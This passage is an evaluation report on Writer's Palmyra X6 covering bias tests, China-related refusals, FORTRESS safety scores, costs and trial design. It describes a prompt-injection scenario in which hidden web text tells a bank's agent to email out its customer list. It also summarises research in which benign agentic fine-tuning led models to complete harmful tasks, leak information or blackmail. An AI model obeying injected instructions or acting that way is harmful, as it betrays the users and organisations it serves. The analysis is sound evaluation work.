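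Without a correction, 40 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms. But correcting for this with a stricter threshold also makes real bias easier to miss, which is a problem because Writer wants to show that there is no bias. An equivalence test would suit that aim better, because it checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin set in advance.

The set of prompts is at least large enough to detect a sizeable overall bias. If the judges score from 1 to 5 and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error on the average is about 0.08. Biases on different topics could still cancel out in the average, for instance if X6 wrote better for the left on climate and better for the right on gun laws. Du and colleagues don't publish confidence intervals or results by topic.

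### What Writer found

The main results for X6 were as follows:

| Test | What it measures | Result for X6 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts, quality | Whether answers for one side are better | No statistically robust difference in English |
| Matched prompts, refusals | How often the model refuses only one side | 1.2% |
| Washington Post questions | Whether a short answer presents both sides | 80% of answers |
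| BBQ, ambiguous items | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the answer | At least 90.9% correct |
| BBQ, clear items | Giving the right answer when the text does settle it | 91–93% correct |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 80.6%, against 81.5% for GLM-5.2 |
| Toxic content | Handling toxic prompts safely | 88% |

An ambiguous BBQ item might mention an older and a younger customer and ask which one couldn't use the bank's app. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. The toxic-content score probably comes from OR-Bench, which has one set of toxic prompts that a model should refuse and another of sensitive but harmless prompts that it should answer (Stanford AIMS Lab, *OR-Bench*).

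X6's mismatch rate of 1.2%, which would be about seven of the 556 families, was the second-lowest in the study. Every model had a rate below 5%, so X6's advantage over most of its rivals can't have been large.

The ranking is also a little unclear, because Du and colleagues refer in different places to eight endpoints, eight models and six models. X6, its base model and four others make six. The other two may be some of the same models with different settings, such as X6 without its system message. If so, the ranking of second out of eight counts some models twice.

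X6 and GLM-5.2 score too close together on TruthfulQA to tell which is better. The gap is about seven questions if Writer used the full set of 817. We would expect a gap this small if Writer's training changed GLM-5.2 very little.

### ModelSlant and the Washington Post

The 80% figure comes from what Du and colleagues call the Washington Post's ModelSlant test, a name that merges two pieces of research. ModelSlant is an academic dashboard built on Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*. In that study, 10,007 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and made 180,126 assessments of their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reported that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning towards Democratic views. They rated Google's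 Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

In June 2026, the Post used the same questions but not the 10,007 raters. It asked each model for answers of no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased*). The newspaper also asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

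Writer followed the Post's categories, so X6's 80% describes the arguments in its answers, not how neutral people think those answers are. An LLM judge can't easily replace the human raters. Hall told his university's business school, Stanford GSB, that AI can't yet accurately predict how users perceive answers.

Du and colleagues describe the sample as 90 answers from 29 questions asked three times each, but that makes 87. The Post probably used 30 questions, which would make 90. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication and critique of the Post's test, counts 180 labels for its six models, or 30 per model. The discrepancy hardly affects the result, since 72 of 90 and 70 of 87 both round to 80%. The small number of questions matters more, because if the three answers to each question tend to agree, the sample is effectively 30 and the 95% margin of error is about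 14 points either way.

X6's first place also applies only to Writer's own run. In the Post's run, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

### The effect of the system message

Du and colleagues tested X6 on these questions with the system message that Writer uses in its service. They don't say what instructions the other models had, or whether X6's message replaced the Post's 30-word limit or came on top of it. The replication found that such instructions can change the outcome completely. These are the shares of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

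| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | About the same | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system message | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions include whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, a policy that most Republicans also oppose. On the remaining questions, with no system message, GPT-5.5 presented both sides in 81.1% of its answers. So GPT-5.5, the most slanted model in the Post's test, can reach about the same figure as X6 when the questions and instructions change.

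Some of the effect seemed to come from a nonpolitical line in the Post's instructions, which told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The word "essay" may have made answers more one-sided because essays often argue for one position, but the difference was within the margin of error.

An instruction about politics can also affect answers directly. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers more neutral. If Writer's message asks for balance and the rivals weren't given the same request, the 80% mostly measures the effect of the message. Running GLM-5.2 with and without the same message would show how much the model itself contributed.

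The version with the message is still the right one to test for a customer who buys Writer's finished service, but the rivals should then be tested with the instructions their own companies use.

Presenting both sides is only one idea of neutrality. One commenter on the replication pointed out that a model could give both sides every time and still recommend the left-leaning policy. A model can also be too even-handed. In the Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument for military conquest.

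### Questions about China

Du and colleagues tested models on questions that are sensitive in China, in five languages, because prompts about the American left and right don't show how a model treats subjects that the Chinese government restricts. X6 answered political questions that DeepSeek V4 refused and that Kimi K3's service blocked before they reached the model. X6 also gave substantive criticism of political leaders in English.

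The only result reported for other languages is that the behaviour "was shown to vary by language". The five languages aren't named and no scores are given, so a reader can't tell whether X6 refuses more in Chinese, gives vaguer answers or repeats official positions.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested older and smaller GLM models, with about 9 billion parameters. They answered questions sensitive in China factually in English but refused some in Chinese. The evidence is thin because there were only 16 Chinese prompts. All of these were accusatory or provocative, while the English set also had milder ones, so some of the difference could come from the phrasing instead of the language.

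*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with more closely matched prompts. It tested ten models, though not GLM, with requests that differed only in the place they concerned, such as help with a peaceful campaign in Beijing, in Washington or in an invented city. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the request concerned China. An equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points showed no meaningful difference between the foreign and invented places, so the models were not simply reacting to a place name.

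The same models were more willing to help someone express an opinion than to help them organise other people, even when the campaign supported the government. They also avoided requests differently in Chinese, where they deflected (responded without giving the help requested) 23% of the time, compared with 2% in English.

A test that counts only refusals can easily miss deflections and slanted answers. In one model family that Frank tested, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations while the answers moved closer to the Chinese government's account. The fact that X6 answers questions that DeepSeek V4 refuses is therefore only weak evidence that X6's answers are accurate. LLM judges can also overcount evasion. Frank found that they reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

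Refusals are also ambiguous. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, notes that a model may refuse to help with claims critical of China because it recognises a harmful request or because it avoids the subject. It separates the two by comparing these claims with harmless ones. In ten of the 19 models tested, willingness to help fell by less than 10 points when the subject was criticism of China.

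Hosting X6 outside Z.ai's servers avoids any filter there, but not restrictions in the weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, warns that products built on open weights can inherit restrictions without their users knowing. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that DeepSeek R1's censorship carried over to models trained on its output.

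None of the categories in Writer's training data concerned politics, so X6 probably treats political subjects much as GLM-5.2 does. In ordinary business work, this could lead a bank's agent researching a Chinese supplier to leave out reports of forced labour in Xinjiang, or to describe Taiwan differently in its English and Chinese drafts. Writer already has the answers needed to show whether this happens.

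### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

Du and colleagues used FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale AI, to test how X6 responds to dangerous requests. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025, *FORTRESS*) had experts word 500 harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards. Of these, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 132 concern political violence and terrorism, and 188 concern fraud and other crime.

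The test pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one, to detect models that stay safe by refusing too much. One harmful request is for a modern version of a famous 1950 robbery, with details of how the thieves disable the security systems. The matching harmless request is only for an account of the original robbery.

Every harmful request also comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer gives specific quantities. The risk score is the average share of these questions that get a yes. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Du and colleagues subtract both from 100, so a higher number is better:

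| Model | Safety on harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | 97.2 |
| X6 without its system message | 55.4 | 97.4 |
| X6 with its system message | 67.0 | 96.4 |

Comparing GLM-5.2 with X6 on its own isolates Writer's training, which lowered the safety score by 3.0 points. The two X6 rows isolate the system message, which raised the score by 11.6 points and led X6 to refuse about five more of the 500 harmless requests. Writer emphasises the gain of 8.6 points over GLM-5.2, which combines the two:

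−3.0 + 11.6 = 8.6.

So all of the improvement came from the message. Du and colleagues don't report a score for GLM-5.2 with the same message. If the message helped the base model as much as it helped X6, GLM-5.2 would score 70.0 and be safer than X6.

Writer's service adds the message automatically. A bank that runs X6 on its own servers would have to add the message itself. Without it, the bank would get the model that scored 55.4. Du and colleagues say the four-bit version of X6 is as safe as the full one, but give no scores for it.

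Writer calls the result with the message "exceptionally good", which seems generous, since X6 still had a risk score of 33.0. On the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Fortress*, that would fall between Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 30.4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 38.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.5. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard includes private prompts and takes a majority vote of three LLM judges, while Writer used a single judge, GPT-5.6-Luna.

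### Whether the anchor preserved refusals

Du and colleagues expected the ASFT penalty, which keeps X6 close to GLM-5.2, to limit changes in refusals too. The three-point fall is small enough to be consistent with that expectation, but it could also be due to chance or a modest real loss.

Scale AI gives margins of error of about 3.4 points for models with similar scores. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the margin on their difference would be about 4.8 points, and the true change could range from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 8. Both models answered the same requests, which usually makes the margin smaller, so the loss may be real. Du and colleagues could check this with the paired methods from their bias study, but they report no such test here.

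Scores also change slightly when someone else runs the benchmark. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a rerun of the political violence section with GPT-4.1 mini. The risk score was 58.5, compared with 59.4 in the original paper.

Even a score of exactly 58.4 would not have shown that the anchor worked, because such light training might have left GLM-5.2's refusals intact anyway. To measure the anchor's effect, Writer would have to train GLM-5.2 on the same examples without the penalty and compare the two versions on FORTRESS.

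A successful anchor preserves a base model's faults as well as its merits. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found several faults that X6 may have inherited. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the assessment, though less often than other Chinese ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but when CAISI gave it tools and ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws, it refused none of them.

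FORTRESS would not reveal that last problem in X6, because it sends single messages to a model without tools, and a model that refuses to explain a crime in a chat can still carry out the steps as an agent. Knight and colleagues also deliberately left out offensive hacking.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Researchers have repeatedly found that training on harmless agent tasks can make a model less safe. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained three small open-weight models on ordinary web tasks, then tested them on both harmless and harmful ones:

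| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training, but only Llama refused fewer. The other two had rarely refused before training, so they may have completed more harmful tasks mainly because they had become better at web tasks in general. Refusals fell more clearly on coding tasks, where the share that GLM-4-9B refused dropped from 13.7% to 1.5%.

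How a response begins helps to explain the loss. All of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Examples of agents at work begin with an action instead, so a model trained on them is more likely to begin with an action, even when the request is harmful.

Writer's examples have the same feature. The student model had to call a tool in its first turn, and the judge scored refusals zero, so the training set should contain no refusals and many examples that open with a tool call. The effect on X6 was probably smaller than in these experiments, because GLM-5.2 already used tools well and would often have opened with a tool call anyway.

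Hahm and colleagues reduced the damage without retraining the models. When they forced every Llama response to begin with "I can't", the model refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then used an automatic search to find better openings, which raised refusals of harmful web tasks by an average of 68% across their models and lowered normal performance by about 2%. Writer's system message is a broadly similar remedy, since it changes the model's instructions but not its weights.

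Training on harmless examples can also make larger models behave harmfully. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use, then put it in situations where it could leak information or blackmail someone to reach a goal. After training on harmless records, it did so in 15.5% of cases, substantially more often than the original model. Removing the harmful actions from a deliberately bad training set made little difference. The effect was narrow, since the models showed no sign of scheming or faking good behaviour in separate tests.

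This result weakens Du and colleagues' argument that Writer's quality filters also make X6 safer by removing looping or off-task tool use before the model can learn it. Such filters can catch a bad action in an example, but they may miss whatever made the harmless records in this experiment harmful to train on.

X6's three-point drop is much smaller than the changes in these studies, which fits its much lighter training. But the studies measured what agents did, while FORTRESS measures what a model writes. Running harmful agent tasks on both X6 and GLM-5.2 would better test whether Writer's training made X6 less safe at the work it is meant for.

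### Prompt injection

An agent can also do harm when its user has asked for something harmless. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, the bank's agent might be comparing rival savings accounts when it opens a web page containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the bank's customer list to an outside address. The model receives the hidden text with the rest of the page and may treat it as a command and call its email tool.

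Du and colleagues acknowledge the risk, since X6's main uses include searching the web and reading documents from outside sources. Each safeguard they recommend leaves a gap:

| Safeguard | How it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Treating tool outputs as untrusted | The agent should not take orders from a web page | The model may still confuse content with instructions |
| A list of permitted tools for each task | An agent with no access to email can't send the list | An attacker can misuse a permitted tool |
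| An isolated environment for code | Malicious code can't reach the bank's other systems | It doesn't cover tools outside that environment |
| A limit on tool calls | It cuts long attacks short | One call may be enough to leak data |
| Human approval of important actions | A person can stop the email | People may approve without reading closely |

Writer's harness sends the model the full catalogue of tools with every request, including tools that the task doesn't need. A list of permitted tools therefore works only if the harness itself blocks calls to any other tool.

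Du and colleagues say that Writer Agent uses all of these safeguards, along with separate guardrail software, and that training can solve only part of the problem. But they report no test of prompt injection for X6 alone or for the complete product.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office, hiding attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models.

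That is encouraging for X6, but Writer's training could have changed it. The training rewards a model for using what its tools return, and Du and colleagues mention no examples in which a tool result contained an attack. CAISI's test also didn't use web pages, where outsiders can plant text most easily. A customer would learn more from a test of Writer Agent that put new attacks in web pages and documents and recorded how often they succeeded and how often the guardrails interrupted legitimate work.

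## Working out the cost and running a trial

In the spring of 2026, some technology companies treated heavy AI use as the mark of a good employee. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. By July the fad was fading, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers that spends $200 a month on each, or $4 million in total.

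Some companies responded by capping AI spending. Uber limited its employees' spending after using up its budget in four months, according to the investor Tunguz. The State of AI, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta and Salesforce also set caps. It also cites a KPMG survey in which only 7% of business leaders reported an established return on AI, and 42% couldn't clearly see where the money went.

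### Who profits from heavy use

Writer complains that the large labs profit from heavy token use, but it does too, because it charges for Writer Agent by the token. Its chief technology officer said in the announcement that "the enterprise wants token consumption to explode" while costs flatten.

But competition pushes the labs to lower the cost of using their models. Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 at 20% less per token than Opus 5 and estimates that typical workloads cost 40% less to run. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* says the company trained the model to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, which could make up for its price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

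Evidence from an earlier OpenAI model only partly supports this. GPT-5.5 has twice the list price of GPT-5.4, and OpenAI expected shorter answers to offset some of the increase. Usage logs from OpenRouter show that costs still rose by 49% to 92%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor*. Answers were 19% to 34% shorter for inputs of more than 10,000 tokens, but 52% longer for inputs of 2,000 to 10,000. The logs don't record how often the work succeeded, so GPT-5.5 may still have saved some customers money by needing fewer attempts.

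### The premium over GLM-5.2

X6 costs $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Z.ai charges $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2. The 20-turn task used earlier to explain the harness has 430,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, so without caching it costs:

- X6: $0.86 + $0.08 = $0.94
- GLM-5.2: $0.60 + $0.04 = $0.65, after rounding

The premium is 29 cents, or about 45%. It pays for Writer's hosting and support, the system message that improved X6's safety score, and a small amount of extra training. Customers can run other models in the harness too, so the premium doesn't pay for that.

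According to Writer's *Pricing*, enterprise customers can connect outside models through Amazon Bedrock or OpenRouter for the provider's price plus 10%. At Z.ai's prices, using GLM-5.2 this way would cost 71 cents for the task, 23 cents less than X6. Writer's own catalogue of outside models, last updated on 17 September, includes GLM 5.1 but not GLM-5.2.

Caching could change the premium a lot. Z.ai charges $0.26 per million cached tokens, which brings the task down to about 19 cents on GLM-5.2. Writer lists no cached price for X6. With the common 90% discount, the task would cost about 22 cents on X6, 16% more than on GLM-5.2. With no discount, it would cost almost five times as much. It makes sense for a buyer to get the cached price in writing before comparing anything else.

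X6 costs more than X5 through the API but less inside Writer Agent. Through the API, the bank's twelve-turn campaign costs about 10 cents on X5 and 25 cents on X6. Inside Writer Agent, Writer charges $5 and $12 for X5, and the same campaign costs 58 cents. Moving to X6 there cuts the cost by more than half, even if the number of tokens stays the same.

In addition to tokens, Writer charges for its Knowledge Graph, which finds information in a company's documents. It charges $0.055 for each page the Knowledge Graph has to scan for text and $0.12 for each web page, so one web page costs as much as the average X6 task in Writer's experiment. Customers who want an agent to do research should ask which of its searches incur this charge.

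### Correcting the rivals' prices

Writer's announcement has the wrong price for three of the four rival models. This table compares it with the providers' own prices, and gives the cost of the 20-turn task without caching:

| Model | Announced price | Provider's price | Task at announced price | Task at provider's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | $2 / $8 | $2 / $8 | $0.94 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $15 / $75 | $5 / $25 | $7.20 | $2.40 |
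| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 / $15 | $3 / $15 | $1.44 | $1.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $15 | $5 / $30 | $2.30 | $2.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.50 / $10 | $2 / $12 | $1.18 | $0.98 |

The $15 and $75 for Opus are the prices of Opus 4.1, an older model that Anthropic has retired from its own service, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. SiliconANGLE's $3 and $15 are the prices of Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* and McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* both give an output price of $30 for GPT-5.5, while the announcement's $15 matches GPT-5.4. The price for Gemini comes from Google and applies to prompts of up to 200,000 tokens.

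The largest correction is to Opus 4.8, which costs 2.6 times as much as X6 on this task, not 7.7 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs only 4% more than X6. Correcting the price of GPT-5.5 makes X6 look slightly better. *Writer launches Palmyra X6 to cut enterprise AI costs* (Lagonsin, 2026) repeated all the announced prices, so buyers may see them elsewhere.

Even correct prices per token can mislead, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Anthropic says that its models from Claude 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its earlier ones. If X6 splits text much as the earlier Claude models did, the task would cost about $3.12 on Opus 4.8. But with Anthropic's five-minute caching it would cost about 84 cents, less than X6 costs without a caching discount.

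X6 has a clearer advantage with very long prompts. Google doubles Gemini's input price above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI doubles GPT-5.5's above 272,000, while Writer lists no such surcharge. A 300,000-token prompt would cost $0.60 on X6, $1.20 on Gemini and $3.00 on GPT-5.5.

Rival models have also become cheaper since August. Anthropic charges $2 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI listed GPT-6 Sol at the same prices in late September. The 20-turn task costs 96 cents on either model, two cents more than on X6. Writer also offers the slightly older Claude Sonnet 5 in its own catalogue at the same prices. X6's price is no longer unusual, so the case for choosing it now depends mainly on how well it works.

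### Adding the cost of failures

Ali and colleagues calculate what their harness would save a company that runs a million tasks a month. The old software costs $0.21 per task, or $210,000 a month, and the new software costs $0.12 per task, or $120,000 a month. The company would save $90,000 a month, or $1.08 million a year.

That calculation treats every task as finished work. Fortune's *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won't* (2026) gives the example of a cheap translation that needs so much human correction that the saving disappears. A better measure is the cost per accepted result:

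(cost of running the tasks + cost of checking + cost of repairs) / number of accepted results.

Suppose that Writer's quality scores are the shares of tasks that succeed, and that an employee on $50 an hour takes six minutes, or $5, to repair each failure. Everyone's results then end up accepted, and the monthly costs, leaving out checking, are:

| Case | Running the tasks | Failures | Repairs | Cost per accepted result |
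|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old harness, 78% succeed | $210,000 | 220,000 | $1,100,000 | $1.31 |
| New harness, 81% succeed | $120,000 | 190,000 | $950,000 | $1.07 |
| New harness, 78% succeed | $120,000 | 220,000 | $1,100,000 | $1.22 |
| New harness, 76% succeed | $120,000 | 240,000 | $1,200,000 | $1.32 |

If quality stays the same, the saving is 7%, not 43%. A fall of 1.8 percentage points in the success rate would cancel that saving, and Writer's 22 tasks are far too few to rule out such a fall. On the multi-step research task, where quality fell from 0.80 to 0.60, the new harness saves 28 cents on tokens but adds a dollar in repair costs.

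For a bank's customer service agent, McKinsey's figures also suggest that tokens often make up 20% to 25% of the costs that vary with use, and human oversight 70% to 75%. Cutting the token bill by 41% would then reduce those costs by only 8% to 10%, and making results easier to check could save more by reducing the oversight needed.

Without caching, Opus 4.8 costs $1.46 more than X6 on the 20-turn task. If a failure costs $5 to repair, Opus would have to succeed on 29 more tasks in every hundred to justify the extra cost. If a failure costs $20, seven or eight more would be enough. X6 is therefore better suited to work where people can spot and fix mistakes cheaply, such as first drafts, than to work where a mistake reaches customers.

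### Designing the trial

A company should run the trial on its own tasks, because Writer chose the tasks used for its published scores. The bank could draw a random sample of last quarter's campaign briefs, product questions and research requests, and add some rare but costly cases. It should write the criteria for an acceptable result before anyone sees the output, and set some tasks aside until it has finished adjusting prompts.

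Each comparison should change one thing:

| What the company wants to know | What stays the same | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| How much the harness saves | A model that runs in both, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its current agent software and Writer Agent |
| Which model works best | Writer Agent | X6, Claude Sonnet 5 and a cheaper model |
| What Writer's training adds | Writer Agent and the system message | X6 and GLM-5.2 |
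| Whether to buy the package | The tasks and the reviewers | Its current system and X6 in Writer Agent |

An enterprise customer can compare Palmyra X6 with GLM-5.2, its base model, by connecting GLM-5.2 through an outside provider. The comparison would answer a question that Writer's papers leave open.

The company should run both versions in the same period and in random order, so that a faster server or a changed web page doesn't favour one of them. It should also run each task several times, since identical runs can end differently, as Liu and Han found. However, running 900 different tasks once is better than running 300 tasks three times, because repetition reduces the effect of luck in each attempt but not in the choice of tasks.

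An LLM judge can score most of the results, but people should grade a random sample without knowing which system produced each one. For each system, they should count how often the judge rejects good work and how often it accepts bad work. If the judge accepts 95% of good results and 10% of bad ones, a true improvement of 3 percentage points will appear as about 2.5. A judge that is more lenient towards one system can make equally good systems score differently.

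The company should work out costs from the invoice and a record of the minutes employees spend on checking and repairs. It should report each type of task separately, since an average would have hidden the fall in Writer's research task.

### How many tasks to run

The number of tasks depends on the size of the difference that matters. For a pass-or-fail test with separate tasks for each version, the usual formula is

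*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 0.78 to 0.81, *n* is about 2,800 tasks per version. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 takes only about 80.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number. Some tasks are easy enough for both versions to pass and some too hard for either, and these tell us nothing about which is better. Only the tasks where the versions disagree do. The fewer of those there are, the less noise hides the 3-point difference:

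| Tasks where the versions disagree | Only the new one passes | Only the old one passes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 17.8% | 14.8% | 2,800 |
| 13% | 8% | 5% | 1,130 |
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 430 |

The first row applies if success on a task with one version is unrelated to success on it with the other, and in that case pairing doesn't help. The later rows are more likely because real tasks differ in difficulty.

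Running 1,130 tasks on both versions would cost less than $400 at Writer's average prices. Grading 2,260 results by hand, at six minutes each, would take about 226 hours. Labor would therefore probably take up most of a trial's budget, so it makes sense to use an automated judge and check a sample of its grades by hand.

Many buyers only need to show that quality didn't fall enough to cancel the saving. If each failure costs $5, the largest acceptable fall in the example above is 1.8 points. Ruling out a fall that large would take about 2,500 paired tasks if the two versions are equally good and disagree on 13% of tasks. At $1 per failure, the largest acceptable fall is 9 points, and about 100 tasks would be enough. Both task counts allow a 5% chance of wrongly approving a version that is worse by exactly the largest acceptable fall. A company with cheap failures can decide after a small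 pilot, while one with expensive failures should expand gradually and keep measuring.

### Seeing where the money goes

Administrators can see monthly token use and spending almost in real time, according to Writer's *Understanding consumption details* (2026). They can view the whole organisation or break the figures down by user, team or Playbook, which lets a finance department charge each team for what it used. The data begins in July 2026, so customers can't use it to compare their usage of X6 with their usage in the first half of the year.

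The page has no breakdown by model, but a company could get one by making a copy of a Playbook for each model in its trial. The page also leaves out employees with lite seats, who have their own monthly credits and appear under a separate billing tab. It shows what a Playbook cost but not whether the result was usable, so the company has to add its own records of accepted work.

Customers pay with credits worth a dollar each. Employees with pro seats share one pool of credits, and when it runs out, the team may lose access until the company buys more from its account executive, according to Writer's *Understanding credits*. One badly designed Playbook could therefore use up everyone's credits. Credits included with the platform also expire at the end of each contract year, which gives customers a reason not to buy too many and perhaps to spend leftover credits on work they don't need.

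The spending limits that Writer announced in August are new. In May 2026, it described them as still in development.

### Choosing a cheaper model

Administrators see each model's price before enabling it, and users pick one of the enabled models at the start of a session. Prices for text models in the catalogue range from $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5 to $0.04 and $0.18 for GPT OSS 120B. Writer's announcement mentions OpenAI models, but the September catalogue has none of OpenAI's flagship text models, so customers who want one would have to connect it themselves.

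Wang said that many companies use Opus for everything, including emails. Ali and colleagues suggest choosing a model by the features a task needs as well as its difficulty. They would send any task that uses sub-agents to X6 or Sonnet 4.6, the only two models they found reliable at delegation. They would use a fast model such as Gemini Flash 3.5 to answer questions using company documents.

They say that this second choice, Flash in the new harness, costs 61% less than Flash in the old harness, with no loss of quality. A customer switching from X6 to Flash in the new harness would save 42%, or 5 cents per task, and the score for finding and using company information would fall from 0.91 to 0.82. If those scores are success rates, the switch saves money only when a failure costs less than about 56 cents. That might be true when an employee notices a poor answer and asks again, but it's unlikely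 when a bank customer gets the wrong fee for a savings account.

Cheap models are more worth using when software can check the result, for example by confirming that every product code in a table exists. The agent can then try the cheap model first and use X6 only if the check fails. The 20-turn task costs about 4 cents on DeepSeek V4 Flash, so trying it first saves money even if it succeeds only one time in 20. Writer doesn't describe an automatic way to switch models like this in Writer Agent, so the customer may have to build it.

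### When a limit stops a task

Writer's public documentation doesn't explain what happens to a running task when it reaches a spending limit. Other companies handle this in different ways. Obvious, an agent company, lets administrators choose between a hard limit, which stops the agent, and one that only flags the overspending, according to its *Credit Limits* (2026). ChatGPT Enterprise users who reach a hard cap get a general message and can't see what their limit was, according to OpenAI's *Setting usage limits for custom roles in ChatGPT Enterprise*.

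Stopping an agent partway can waste most of the money spent on the run. If a limit stops the 20-turn task after 18 turns, the company has paid 81 cents and has no result. Restarting from the beginning brings the total to $1.75. Writer's harness can save a run and resume it after an approval. It could in principle do the same after a limit, but Writer doesn't say that it does.

The damage is worse if the agent has started changing things outside the harness. If the bank's agent stops after emailing 4,000 of 10,000 customers, a second run could email the same people again. An agent that stops after updating a price list but before updating the website leaves the two in conflict.

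Letting a task finish is usually cheap by comparison. With the same amount of text per turn, a run that reached the harness's limit of 50 turns would cost about $3.85 without caching, though sub-agents or large documents could raise that. A sensible policy is to alert the team early, refuse new tasks once the budget is spent, and stop tasks already running only at a much higher emergency limit. During the trial, the company should set a very low limit to see what happens to a task that is halfway through sending test emails.
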